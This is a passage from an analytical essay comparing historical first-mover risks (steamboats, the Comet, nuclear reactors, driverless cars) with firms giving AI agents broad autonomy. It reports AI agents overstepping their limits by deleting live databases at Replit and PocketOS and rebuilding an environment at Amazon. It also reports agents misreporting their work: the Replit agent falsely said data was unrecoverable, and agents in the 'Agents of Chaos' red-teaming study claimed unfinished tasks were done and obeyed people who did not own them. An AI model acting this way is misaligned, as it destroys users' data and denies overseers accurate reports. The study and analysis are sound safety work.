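Histories of single industries can fill part of the gap in the research on first movers, because accident inquiries and sales records often show which firms took more risk and what happened to them. Four useful cases are American steamboats, the first jet airliners, the nuclear reactors of the 1960s and driverless cars. In each case it matters who took the extra risk, who gained, who was hurt, whether rivals copied the risky practice before anyone knew the results, and what ended it.

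This section uses these cases because they are well documented and differ a lot from one another. They can show that a mechanism occurs, but not how often. Famous disasters are also better documented than careless firms that got lucky or careful firms that quietly went bankrupt.

### Steamboats that kept their fires burning

Steamboats on the Mississippi, the Ohio and other western rivers lost time whenever they stopped for passengers or freight, so crews kept making steam at the dock to avoid having to build up pressure again. But the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. As the water level fell, the fire weakened the exposed metal. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that this is why most explosions happened at or near docks.

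Racing between captains is the popular explanation, but Langlois and colleagues call it a "legendary but perhaps debatable" cause. Kentucky banned steamboat races and made owners liable for injuries during them, according to the Kentucky Historical Society. If the main problem was at the docks, the ban would not have addressed it.

Boats were also short of people who understood steam, and some engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months. Many owners were *judgment-proof*, meaning they had too little money to pay for the harm they caused, so the threat of damages only partly deterred them.

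The table shows what happened on the western rivers. Its counts are the accident rates in Langlois and colleagues' draft multiplied by the draft's estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1833–38 | 59 | 719 | 23 | 279 |
| 1839–44 | 48 | 366 | 10 | 76 |
| 1845–52 | 103 | 1,191 | 9 | 99 |
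| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2 | 28 |

Steamboat travel grew so quickly that explosions stayed common even as each journey became safer. There were 14 explosions in 1838 and 16 in 1850, although people travelled almost three times as many miles by steamboat in 1850. Someone who followed the news would have had little reason to think steamboats were improving.

Congress passed the first federal safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the deaths at 151, while the estimates in Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* work out to more than 180. The law required inspections twice a year but didn't specify what counted as a safe boiler. The inspector's only pay for the work was a $5 fee from the boat owner for each inspection, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence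 unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued.

Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the 1838 law. That is surprising, because the table shows that the explosion rate fell by more than half in the six years after it passed. Their finding depends on treating most of the fall as part of a longer trend, and they didn't publish the regression that tested it. The law may have had a larger effect than they concluded.

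The evidence for the second law is stronger. From 1853 the government paid the inspectors, who had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could also license engineers and order repairs. Each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case to prevent tampering. Langlois and colleagues estimate that the explosion rate fell by about 65% beyond the existing trend. Projecting that trend forward gives about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. No other year they tested as the turning point fitted as well as 1852.

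But equipment was also improving around the time the law passed. In the years just before 1852, owners fitted many boats with the "doctor", a separate pump that kept feeding water to the boilers while the boat was stopped. This removed the danger that had caused so many explosions at the dock. Glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends spread at about the same time. Some of the improvement after 1852 may therefore be due to the pump rather than the inspectors, though the law also made owners adopt some of this equipment sooner.

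Regulation sped up an improvement in steamboat safety that had already begun, so Narayanan and Kapoor are only partly right to list steamboats among the races to the bottom that ended once regulation made firms bear the cost of accidents. The 1852 law probably did save many lives, but the explosion rate had already fallen by about four-fifths since the late 1820s. Mechanics had made many small improvements, and in the 1830s the government paid for experiments in which researchers blew up boilers.

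The steamboats give clear evidence that owners' risk-taking harmed others, since passengers died so that owners could save time. They don't show that recklessness helped any owner win. Nearly all the boats used the same kind of engine and pump, so they shared the main risk, and nobody has compared the profits of careful and careless owners. Some owners asked for stricter rules. Businessmen pushed for the licensing of engineers, and Langlois and colleagues suggest that this may have solved a prisoner's dilemma, in which an owner who paid for a qualified engineer would have had higher costs than a rival who didn't.

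### The Comet's windows and Boeing's later start

A steamboat owner could at least see that low water was dangerous. De Havilland, the British company that built the first jet airliner, had tested the airliner more strictly than the rules required and believed it was safe.

The Comet was still a commercial gamble. The state airline BOAC and the government agreed to buy it in January 1947, two and a half years before a prototype flew. To make jet engines economical, the Comet had to be very light and cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners. The pressure difference between its cabin and the outside air was about 50% greater than usual. The Comet began carrying passengers in May 1952.

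On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. On 8 April another crashed near Naples and killed 21. The official inquiry report, the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), traced the Elba crash to metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads. Each flight stretched the cabin slightly, and eventually it burst. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, investigators recovered too little of the Naples aircraft to be certain why it crashed, but what they found was consistent with metal fatigue.

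De Havilland had tested the cabin but, by bad luck, missed the problem. The rules required a cabin designed to withstand twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed for two and a half times the working pressure and tested cabin sections to twice. In 1953 it pressurised the front section 18,000 times before a crack at a window corner ended the test. No Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the margin seemed enormous.

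After the crashes, government engineers put a complete Comet in a water tank and simulated repeated flights. Its cabin failed after 3,060 flights, including the 1,230 it had actually made. The inquiry partly explained why de Havilland's test section had lasted longer. Earlier tests at double pressure had permanently stretched the metal around the section's windows, which reduced the stress there afterwards and made the section more durable than the aircraft that carried passengers.

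Even 3,060 flights was not a safe limit, since the Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft only 900 when they crashed. The inquiry explains that under high stress, apparently identical structures can differ in lifespan by a factor of at least nine, so a single test can't show whether the specimen was typical or unusually strong. Similarly, a firm that tries one agent for a few months can't tell whether its results are typical or unusually good.

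The inquiry found that de Havilland had followed good engineering practice and that nobody had been negligent. *Time* magazine's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* gave a harsher impression of the hearings, reporting that they blamed faulty design and manufacturing. The accounts are compatible, because a design can be faulty even if its designers had no good reason to know.

Engineers had already studied metal fatigue for a century. Time reported that Counsel for the Crown opened the hearings by citing Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that fatigue will bring down an airliner. But until about the middle of 1952, designers had not realised that a pressure cabin needed special precautions against fatigue. They also didn't know how high the stress was at the corners of the Comet's windows. De Havilland's figure of 28,000 pounds per square inch was an average over two or three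 inches of metal, while the stress at the edge was probably above 40,000. By building a lighter aircraft to fly higher, the company had left itself less room for such an error.

The decision to resume flights after Elba is harder to defend. BOAC suspended its Comet services at once, and a committee of the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator looked for possible causes and considered fire the most likely. Engineers modified everything they could think of, and the Air Safety Board advised the minister to let the Comet fly again while admitting that it had found no satisfactory cause. Flights resumed on 23 March, about ten weeks after the crash, and the Naples aircraft crashed 16 days later.

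Nobody on the committee seems to have ignored a known danger, and the inquiry accepted that no one had wilfully taken unnecessary risks. But the first crash was still unexplained, so it was possible that none of the modifications had fixed the real fault. The airline and the manufacturer also had a great deal to lose from a long grounding. The second crash hurt them much more than that would have, since four years passed before a Comet carried commercial passengers again.

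Boeing took a different kind of risk in 1952, when its board approved about $16 million, a large sum for the company, for a jet prototype that no airline had ordered. The prototype flew in July 1954, after the Naples crash but before the inquiry's hearings. The first production 707 flew in December 1957, so Boeing had almost three years to study the published findings. This is close to the free-rider story, because other manufacturers learned about pressure cabins from crashes that killed passengers and damaged de Havilland's business.

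Boeing succeeded partly because it learned from the Comet, but also because its 707 was larger. A redesigned Comet began transatlantic service in October 1958, three weeks before the 707, but the 707 carried far more passengers, which lowered an airline's cost per seat. Boeing sold more than 800 of them, while de Havilland built 114 Comets of all types. Without the crashes, the Comet would have had several more years to win customers, but it would eventually have faced the same larger rival.

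### Reactors sold at a loss

The makers of the first large American reactors risked money rather than lives. In the early 1960s most American utilities saw no reason to replace coal with nuclear power. General Electric (GE) and Westinghouse persuaded them by selling *turnkey* plants, which the manufacturer designed and built for a fixed price so that the utility only had to "turn the key". GE's programme began in 1963, and *The Old GE, 1886-1986* (Wise, 2024) describes it as a symbol of the company's impatience to see its large investments pay off. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* says these plants amounted to loss leaders, products sold cheaply to attract later business.

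Both manufacturers lost significant sums on the 14 turnkey plants, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017). But they and their preferred reactor designs came to lead the industry. They had accepted a loss in return for a strong position, as the winner-take-most argument predicts.

The fixed prices misled other buyers. Suppose a manufacturer spends $100 million to build a nuclear plant but charges the first utility a fixed price of $65 million. A second utility compares that price with the $75 million cost of a coal plant and concludes that nuclear power is cheaper. By the time the second utility orders, the manufacturer has stopped offering fixed prices, so copying the first utility's successful purchase means paying the full $100 million.

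Utilities' orders for nuclear plants soared in 1966 and 1967, although the first turnkey plant, Oyster Creek in New Jersey, didn't begin commercial operation until December 1969. The utilities had no operating results to go on, so they followed one another's purchases. People later called this the "great bandwagon market".

Official reports gave buyers little warning. The 1964 to 1968 volumes of an annual series on the industry never mentioned construction delays or cost overruns, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 1*. This was partly because many early plants were simple and went up quickly, but also because GE and Westinghouse absorbed the overruns on turnkey plants and did not discuss them widely. The government's Atomic Energy Commission did not acknowledge serious cost and schedule problems until about 1969, according to *Nuclear Plant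 Construction Delay and Cost 4*.

Failure can be undersampled in this way even if no firm disappears. Observers could see every turnkey plant and its price, but not the loss, which appeared in the manufacturer's accounts instead of the utility's. A firm that copies a rival's use of agents could underestimate the cost in the same way if the rival had a temporary discount, or if the agent's vendor had quietly paid for the agent's errors.

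The rush has other possible explanations besides imitation. Almost every utility expected electricity demand to keep growing strongly for many years, so they shared a reason to order large plants at the same time. The Department of Energy also mentions optimistic assumptions about economies of scale. The low turnkey prices made it easier to believe that nuclear power was the right choice, but the utilities would have built some kind of power plant anyway.

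The boom ended for financial reasons. Construction took longer and cost more than utilities had expected, and their demand forecasts collapsed in the mid-1970s. By the end of September 1974 they had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The industry's expansion had already stalled when the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 made its position worse. The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* counts 40 cancellations in the four years before the accident and 61 in the years after it.

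WISE International's *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs* says that utilities ordered 240 reactors in about a decade and cancelled more than half. WISE campaigns against nuclear power, but the other counts also show cancellations on a very large scale. Utilities and their customers bore much of the cost, while GE and Westinghouse led a market that had almost stopped growing.

The cancellations didn't change which reactor design dominated. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant, came to dominate even though people considered other designs better. The design had a head start because the United States Navy had adopted and developed it early for submarines. Cowan attributes its dominance to *increasing returns*, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it.

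An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the first light-water reactor costs 100, the first reactor of a better design costs 90, and each design's cost falls by 10% every time the number built doubles. Once 16 light-water reactors exist, the next costs about 66. The first reactor of the better design still costs 90, so a utility chooses light water. If utilities had built 16 of the better design instead, the next would have cost about 59. Each utility makes a sensible choice, but together they stay with the worse technology, which economists call *lock-in*.

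Real reactors didn't become steadily cheaper in this way, so the light-water design must have kept its lead partly for other reasons. Suppliers, engineers and regulators were familiar with the design, which would have made any alternative look riskier. Experts may also have been wrong about the alternatives, since nobody built enough of them to find out. Still, Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* agrees with Cowan that factors outside the technology largely drove the choice of light water.

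Lock-in matters for AI agents because a bad practice could persist after the firms that spread it fail. If an industry rebuilt its software and dismissed its clerks on the assumption that agents act alone, restoring human approval later would be expensive for a firm that wanted it. But a permission setting is much easier to change than a reactor, so any lock-in would have to come from the staff and systems around it.

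### Driverless cars after Uber's crash

Driverless cars are the closest of the four cases to AI agents, because companies in both fields have to decide when software may act without a person ready to intervene. The record mostly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety helped the safer companies succeed, but it also fits other explanations.

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, as she walked her bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever its own system was driving. It had also reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one, and the person in this car was looking at her phone.

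The board blamed the operator for failing to watch the road. It also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and for doing too little to prevent operators from becoming complacent. This is the same problem as the rubber-stamping at the refund desk. Uber had a human supervisor in the car, but it relied on her to stay alert while a machine usually got things right, which people do badly. In December 2020 Uber handed its driverless-car unit to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in the combined business.

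Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors (GM), got further. On 10 August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

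Cruise's handling of regulators made the damage to the company much worse. Its early accounts left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, and its chief executive resigned within weeks. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That December GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. GM said expanding the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market.

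Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. It opened a fully driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020 and added cities gradually. In February 2026 it said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. A software recall in December 2025 covered about 3,000 of its vehicles. The fleet was growing quickly, so these numbers will soon be out of date.

Waymo also publishes the best-known crash figures. It reports that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury over 127 million driverless miles, through September 2025, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo's researchers made the comparison, although a scientific journal published an earlier version. The distance is too short to show yet whether the cars cause fewer deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles,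 so human drivers would have been involved in only one or two deaths over that distance.

Waymo has had failures too. The recall followed reports that its cars had passed stopped school buses, and in January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo has a reputation for caution partly because none of its mistakes has been as serious as Uber's. Denrell's point about judging decisions by their results applies here too.

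Cruise is the best comparison for Waymo, because it also had billions of dollars and received the same San Francisco permission on the same day. Money and permits therefore can't fully explain why Waymo grew and Cruise closed. But the comparison doesn't clearly show that caution won, because Cruise lost its permits over both a crash and the way it reported that crash. A more candid company might have kept them or recovered them sooner.

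But Cruise was also unlucky, since another driver caused the first impact. Waymo also had an earlier start than Cruise and an exceptionally rich parent, Alphabet, that kept funding it through years of losses. In February 2026, Waymo announced another $16 billion of investment. This funding let Waymo delay its expansion without running out of cash. Caution then helped it keep its permits, and the permits helped it raise more money. These causes are too closely connected to separate with so few companies. Waymo's care was probably necessary for its lead, but it probably would not have been enough without Alphabet.

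Tesla, however, has taken a different kind of risk and is still in business. It sells driver-assistance software to ordinary customers, who must supervise it and remain responsible for the car. It relies mainly on cameras, while Waymo also uses lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Tesla can therefore collect experience from very many cars at low cost, and its customers and other road users bear some of the danger.

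Courts have begun to make Tesla pay for part of that harm. In August 2025 a Florida jury found it partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot system and ordered it to pay about $243 million, which a company of its size could easily survive. Tesla said it would appeal.

Tesla was much more cautious when it started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. It used a small number of cars with an employee in the passenger seat, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. By then it had reported 14 crashes in Austin to federal regulators. Tesla withheld the descriptions of these crashes from the public, and many such reports concern minor bumps, so the count can't fairly be compared with Waymo's injury rate. Tesla had also done far less driving than Waymo without an employee on board.

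If Tesla's cheaper approach eventually overtakes Waymo's, the driverless-car case will support the opposite conclusion. So far, Tesla has made most of its profit from selling cars, so its survival shows that a company can absorb the cost of risky software. It doesn't show that the software has won a market.

### Which premises the cases support

| Case | Who took more risk | Who gained and who was harmed | Did others copy before the results were known? | What ended or changed the practice |
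|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Most boats, because they shared a design | Owners saved time; passengers and crew died | Owners shared a design, but no reckless winner stands out | Better pumps and gauges, then the 1852 law |
| Comet and 707 | De Havilland on technology, Boeing on finance | Boeing gained most; passengers died and de Havilland lost its lead | Boeing committed to jets early, but finished the 707 after the inquiry | Two crashes, a grounding and a public inquiry |
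| 1960s reactors | GE and Westinghouse, then the utilities | The manufacturers gained position but lost money; utilities and customers paid for overruns | Yes, on a large scale | Rising costs and falling demand forecasts |
| Driverless cars | Uber and Cruise in testing and operation, Tesla through its customers | Waymo has gained most so far; road users were hurt | Little sign that rivals copied Uber or Cruise | Crashes, suspended permits and owners who stopped paying; Tesla continues |

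The premise with the broadest support is that some of the harm falls on outsiders. Passengers and pedestrians were hurt by decisions they hadn't made, and electricity customers paid for other people's forecasts. There is also good evidence that safety measures take time or money. Steamboat crews saved time by keeping up steam, and Uber needed fewer employees once it cut back to one operator per car.

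Only the reactor case strongly supports the copying argument. Utilities followed one another years before they could have known whether the plants were a good investment, and hidden losses made the first purchases look better than they were. But the utilities copied a financial decision. The Comet case is evidence against the copying argument, because the plane's public failure gave Boeing time to avoid the same mistake.

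The cases give the least support to the premise that a few risk-takers win on a very large scale. De Havilland, Uber and Cruise all lost their positions, and the steamboat records don't show who won. GE and Westinghouse come closest to fitting the premise, but the market they led soon shrank. Boeing won, but it did so by risking its own money on a prototype, which is very different from skipping a safety check.

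None of the four industries had a reckless winner that others widely copied. The reactor boom involved widespread copying, but not of recklessness about safety. Uber was reckless, but others didn't follow its example. Correction usually came only after people had died. Tesla is the only risk-taker whose outcome is still undecided, and it is also the one most able to survive being wrong.

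## What has happened to firms that gave agents broad autonomy

Ordinary firms have let AI agents act on their systems only since about 2025, so the record is much shorter than the one for steamboats or reactors. If the argument is right, we should start to see many risky adopters fail and a few make enormous gains. The published cases so far show neither. Firms recovered from the best-known accidents, and the best-documented gains are cost savings and faster programming.

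### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's coding agent. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr says this erased 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had ordered the agent to stop changing things, including eleven times in capital letters. But Replit used a single database for both testing and real use, so the agent was working on live data the whole time. SaaStr writes that it had never imagined this setup. Access to real records came with the product, so Lemkin hadn't decided to trust the agent with them.

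The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it manually, Fortune (2025) reported. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demonstration, but the data was real, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit's chief executive promised him a refund, and the company began separating test databases from live ones within days. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database. But if the agent deletes a column from the test database, publishing the app deletes it from the live one too, so a user who publishes without checking could still lose real data. After the incident, SaaStr advised using such tools for prototypes and keeping traditional methods for critical systems.

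PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a more serious accident in April 2026. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a test environment. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live database. The deletion took about nine seconds, which is too fast for an off-switch to be of much use. Crane was monitoring the agent but could do nothing, according to *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from the English accountants' institute ICAEW.

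Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains what happened from the perspective of Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent found a token, a kind of stored password, on the user's computer. Railway offers tokens that work for only one project, but this one gave access to everything in the account. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion command sent by software took effect at once.

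The disruption lasted about 30 hours and effectively halted business for some of PocketOS's clients, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Railway's website showed the backups as gone, but Railway still had copies and restored them within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours. Crane told ABC News "I thought we were protected", but said he was still "extremely bullish" on AI.

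Lemkin and Crane took a risk they didn't know about, whereas the argument that risky adopters win assumes that bold firms knowingly accept danger in exchange for speed. If a researcher had asked either man, the day before an agent deleted his live data, whether that could happen, he would probably have said no, and the researcher would have recorded a bold adopter as a cautious one.

### Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times

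In December 2025, a cost-tracking tool for customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, stopped working in part of mainland China. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and it deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in, causing a 13-hour interruption. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and no second person had to approve the change, although Amazon normally requires this.

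Amazon blames user error. It says someone had misconfigured the engineer's access, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It calls the event extremely limited, saying it affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. In both, an engineer had broader permissions than intended and Kiro was involved. Amazon told the Financial Times that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", but access controls are one of the main ways a firm sets an agent's autonomy. Amazon also began requiring a second person to review access to live systems, which is how it might have responded to an autonomy problem.

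A second dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor until someone deleted the reference. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. Fortune (2026) repeated a report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

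Amazon denies most of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It also says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI, and that it introduced no new approval rules for engineers using AI. According to Amazon, the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

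If that is right, the agent in this incident only gave advice. A person had to act on it before it could affect the shopping site, and that didn't prevent the mistake. Yet OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in its incident database, attributes the outages to code changes made with AI and lists AWS among the affected services. Amazon denies both claims. The entry's summary is AI-generated. Anyone who counts such entries to measure the danger of autonomy may be including an accident in which no agent acted autonomously.

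### Klarna hires people and expands its agent

Klarna's return to human customer service was smaller than the headlines suggested. Finextra reported that the payments company had let its workforce shrink from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year by not replacing people who left, and that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reach 2,000. In May 2025, Klarna began testing a system in which people work remotely as customer-service agents, under an arrangement modeled on Uber's with its drivers. But a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and still wasn't replacing most of the employees who left.

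By November 2025, Klarna's AI assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time human agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, Siemiatkowski said, according to Customer Experience Dive. A Forrester analyst said that Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI, but Klarna corrected this by adding people and kept the assistant.

Saving $60 million is valuable but doesn't transform a company of Klarna's size. Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025) gives revenue of $903 million for the third quarter of 2025. Even if Klarna saved all $60 million in one year, that would be less than 2% of annual revenue at that rate.

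Klarna's results since then don't settle whether the strategy worked. Klarna (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $1,009 million, up 12%, and a net loss of $65 million, down from $95 million a year earlier. Its shares last closed before those results at $13.63, about two-thirds below the $40 at which Klarna first sold them, according to the German investor article *Klarna-Aktie* (2026). Credit losses and accounting rules also affect these numbers, and Klarna's wider margins came largely from its American business.

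The case is also only partly about broad autonomy. Much of customer service is answering questions, and a poor answer annoys a customer but doesn't move any money. That makes it easier to experiment and to stop. ICAEW reports, for example, that McDonald's ended a three-year trial of AI order-taking at its drive-throughs after customers posted about orders such as ice cream topped with bacon. McDonald's could go back to having employees take the orders.

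### What stood behind the successes

Programmers have some of the strongest success stories. In 2026 Jarred Sumner described using agents to rewrite Bun, the widely used program he created for running JavaScript, in the programming language Rust without changing its behaviour.

This job suits agents unusually well because the old version shows what the new one should do. If the two behave differently, the new one is probably wrong, and automated tests can find many such differences without anyone reading the code. Bun already had a large set of tests. Developers can also keep using the old version until they trust the new one, and discard the new one if they never do. Sumner knew the program better than almost anyone, so he was well placed to judge the agents' work. He also had an interest in the result, because Anthropic, which sells coding agents, bought Bun in December 2025.

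Agents on such a project can work for a long time without anyone approving each step. But they don't quite have broad autonomy, because their mistakes don't affect users until someone releases the new version. The PocketOS agent was also supposed to be working in a test environment, but it found a way to reach something important outside it.

Fin, the software company that tripled its output, also had measurement and fast feedback in place. In both cases, capable engineers removed some approvals but kept other checks, so neither is a good example of recklessness paying off. Both cases are also about producing software faster, which is much less than winning a market.

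Leib reports that Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in complete control of hiring, ordering, stock and design. The company calls the shop an experiment and doesn't claim that this is the best way to run a business.

### More code, but not yet more firms with profits

Larger samples suggest that firms are adopting agents faster than they are profiting from them. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any impact on earnings before interest and tax was flat at 37%.

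This result doesn't fit the claim that agents quickly raise most users' profits, but it doesn't rule out a few enormous winners. Suppose 37 of 100 firms gain from AI. If each gains $3.7 million, the total is about $137 million. The total would be the same if 36 gained $1 million each and one gained $101 million. The answer to McKinsey's question would be 37% in both cases.

Writing code is only one step in selling software, which may explain part of the gap between adoption and profit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. So at the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

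This result could mean that releases are waiting for people to review the code. If so, a firm could speed them up by dropping the review, which gives it a reason to take more risk. But the result could also mean that customers don't want more software, in which case dropping the review would add risk and very little revenue. The lack of extra downloads fits the second explanation better, although downloads may take time to respond.

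Other figures are also disappointing. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software. It found that after workers adopted AI tools, their time on email and messaging more than doubled and their uninterrupted work fell by 9%. Fortune mentions an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return. That rate would be compatible with a few large winners, but it doesn't measure the size of their gains. All these figures compare firms or workers by whether they use AI, not by how much they let agents do alone.

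### Twenty researchers try to break six agents

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a February 2026 experiment that tested what can go wrong when agents have very few restrictions. The researchers used OpenClaw to set up six agents, each on an isolated virtual computer. The agents had email accounts and could talk to people on the chat service Discord. They could run any command on their own machines, in some cases with full administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions.

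Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to trick or break a group of AI agents. The team found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and spread unsafe practices to one another.

In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, asked her to confirm, and went ahead after she approved twice. The agent lost access to its mail. The confirmation step worked as designed, but the person confirming had no authority over the account. Similarly, a refund agent that asked customers to approve their own refunds would have human approval for every payment, but from people without the authority to give it.

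In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that they hadn't. Similarly, the Replit agent made a false statement about lost data. A manager who supervises an agent by reading its reports may therefore miss its failures.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such weaknesses exist, and they state that they did not estimate how often these cause trouble. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. A careful firm would do better, but a hurried firm might do something similar, and these failures appeared within two weeks.

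The agents also usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act independently. An instruction to answer email when appropriate took several days to refine, because at first an agent kept replying to messages it had already answered. So a firm that removes its approval steps won't necessarily gain the speed it hoped for.

### What incident surveys count

Surveys of companies report far more incidents than the handful of published accidents. Economist Enterprise (2026) surveyed more than 800 people in business and reports that 98% of organisations have had a "disruptive agent-related incident". Rubrik, which sponsored the survey, sells tools for recovering from such incidents. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a much smaller share of firms had incidents that affected the business or its customers.

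Part of the gap may come from the countries surveyed, but the wording probably matters more. An agent crash that delays a report by an hour could count as disruptive, and so could the loss of a company's entire database. We therefore can't tell from the 98% figure whether agents are dangerous or merely unreliable.

In the Economist Enterprise survey, 90% of leaders said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them, which the survey attributes to competitive pressure. This is some of the best evidence that firms using agents, and not only AI developers, feel pressure to race. But it is easy to agree with a statement in a survey, and respondents may prefer to blame competition rather than their own planning.

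Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, commissioned another widely reported survey. In August 2025, the polling firm Harris interviewed 812 senior data managers at companies with at least about $1 billion in revenue, according to Tech Touch Asia's *Dataiku* (2025). Frontier Enterprise's *3 in 4 data leaders worry about trust in AI agent deployments* reports that 59% of them had experienced business problems from AI hallucinations or inaccuracies in the past year. The question covered problems from any kind of AI, including a chatbot giving an employee a wrong figure.

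In the same survey, 74% said they would return to human-run processes if AI errors exceeded 6%. For the shop with 1,000 refund requests a day, that limit would allow up to 60 mistakes daily. It also doesn't account for how serious each error is, so an agent that completes 9,999 tasks correctly and then deletes the database would be well within the limit, with an error rate of 0.01%.

Many of these managers do hold agents back. According to IT Brief UK, 58% of those in the US had delayed or blocked an agent's deployment in the past year, as had 59% in France and Germany and 43% in the UK. The UK figure comes from only 102 respondents, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points. Still, caution before an accident seems common, and a count of accidents would not include it.

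Other firms may have given agents broad autonomy without deciding to. Deloitte reports that about 80% of the organisations it surveyed lack mature controls for agents, such as clear limits on which decisions an agent can make without human approval. ICAEW cites a survey by the data-monitoring software company Monte Carlo, in which 64% of respondents said their organisations had deployed agents before feeling fully prepared. Deloitte and Monte Carlo both sell help with the problem they describe, but PocketOS's token shows how easily an unprepared firm can give an agent more access than it intended.

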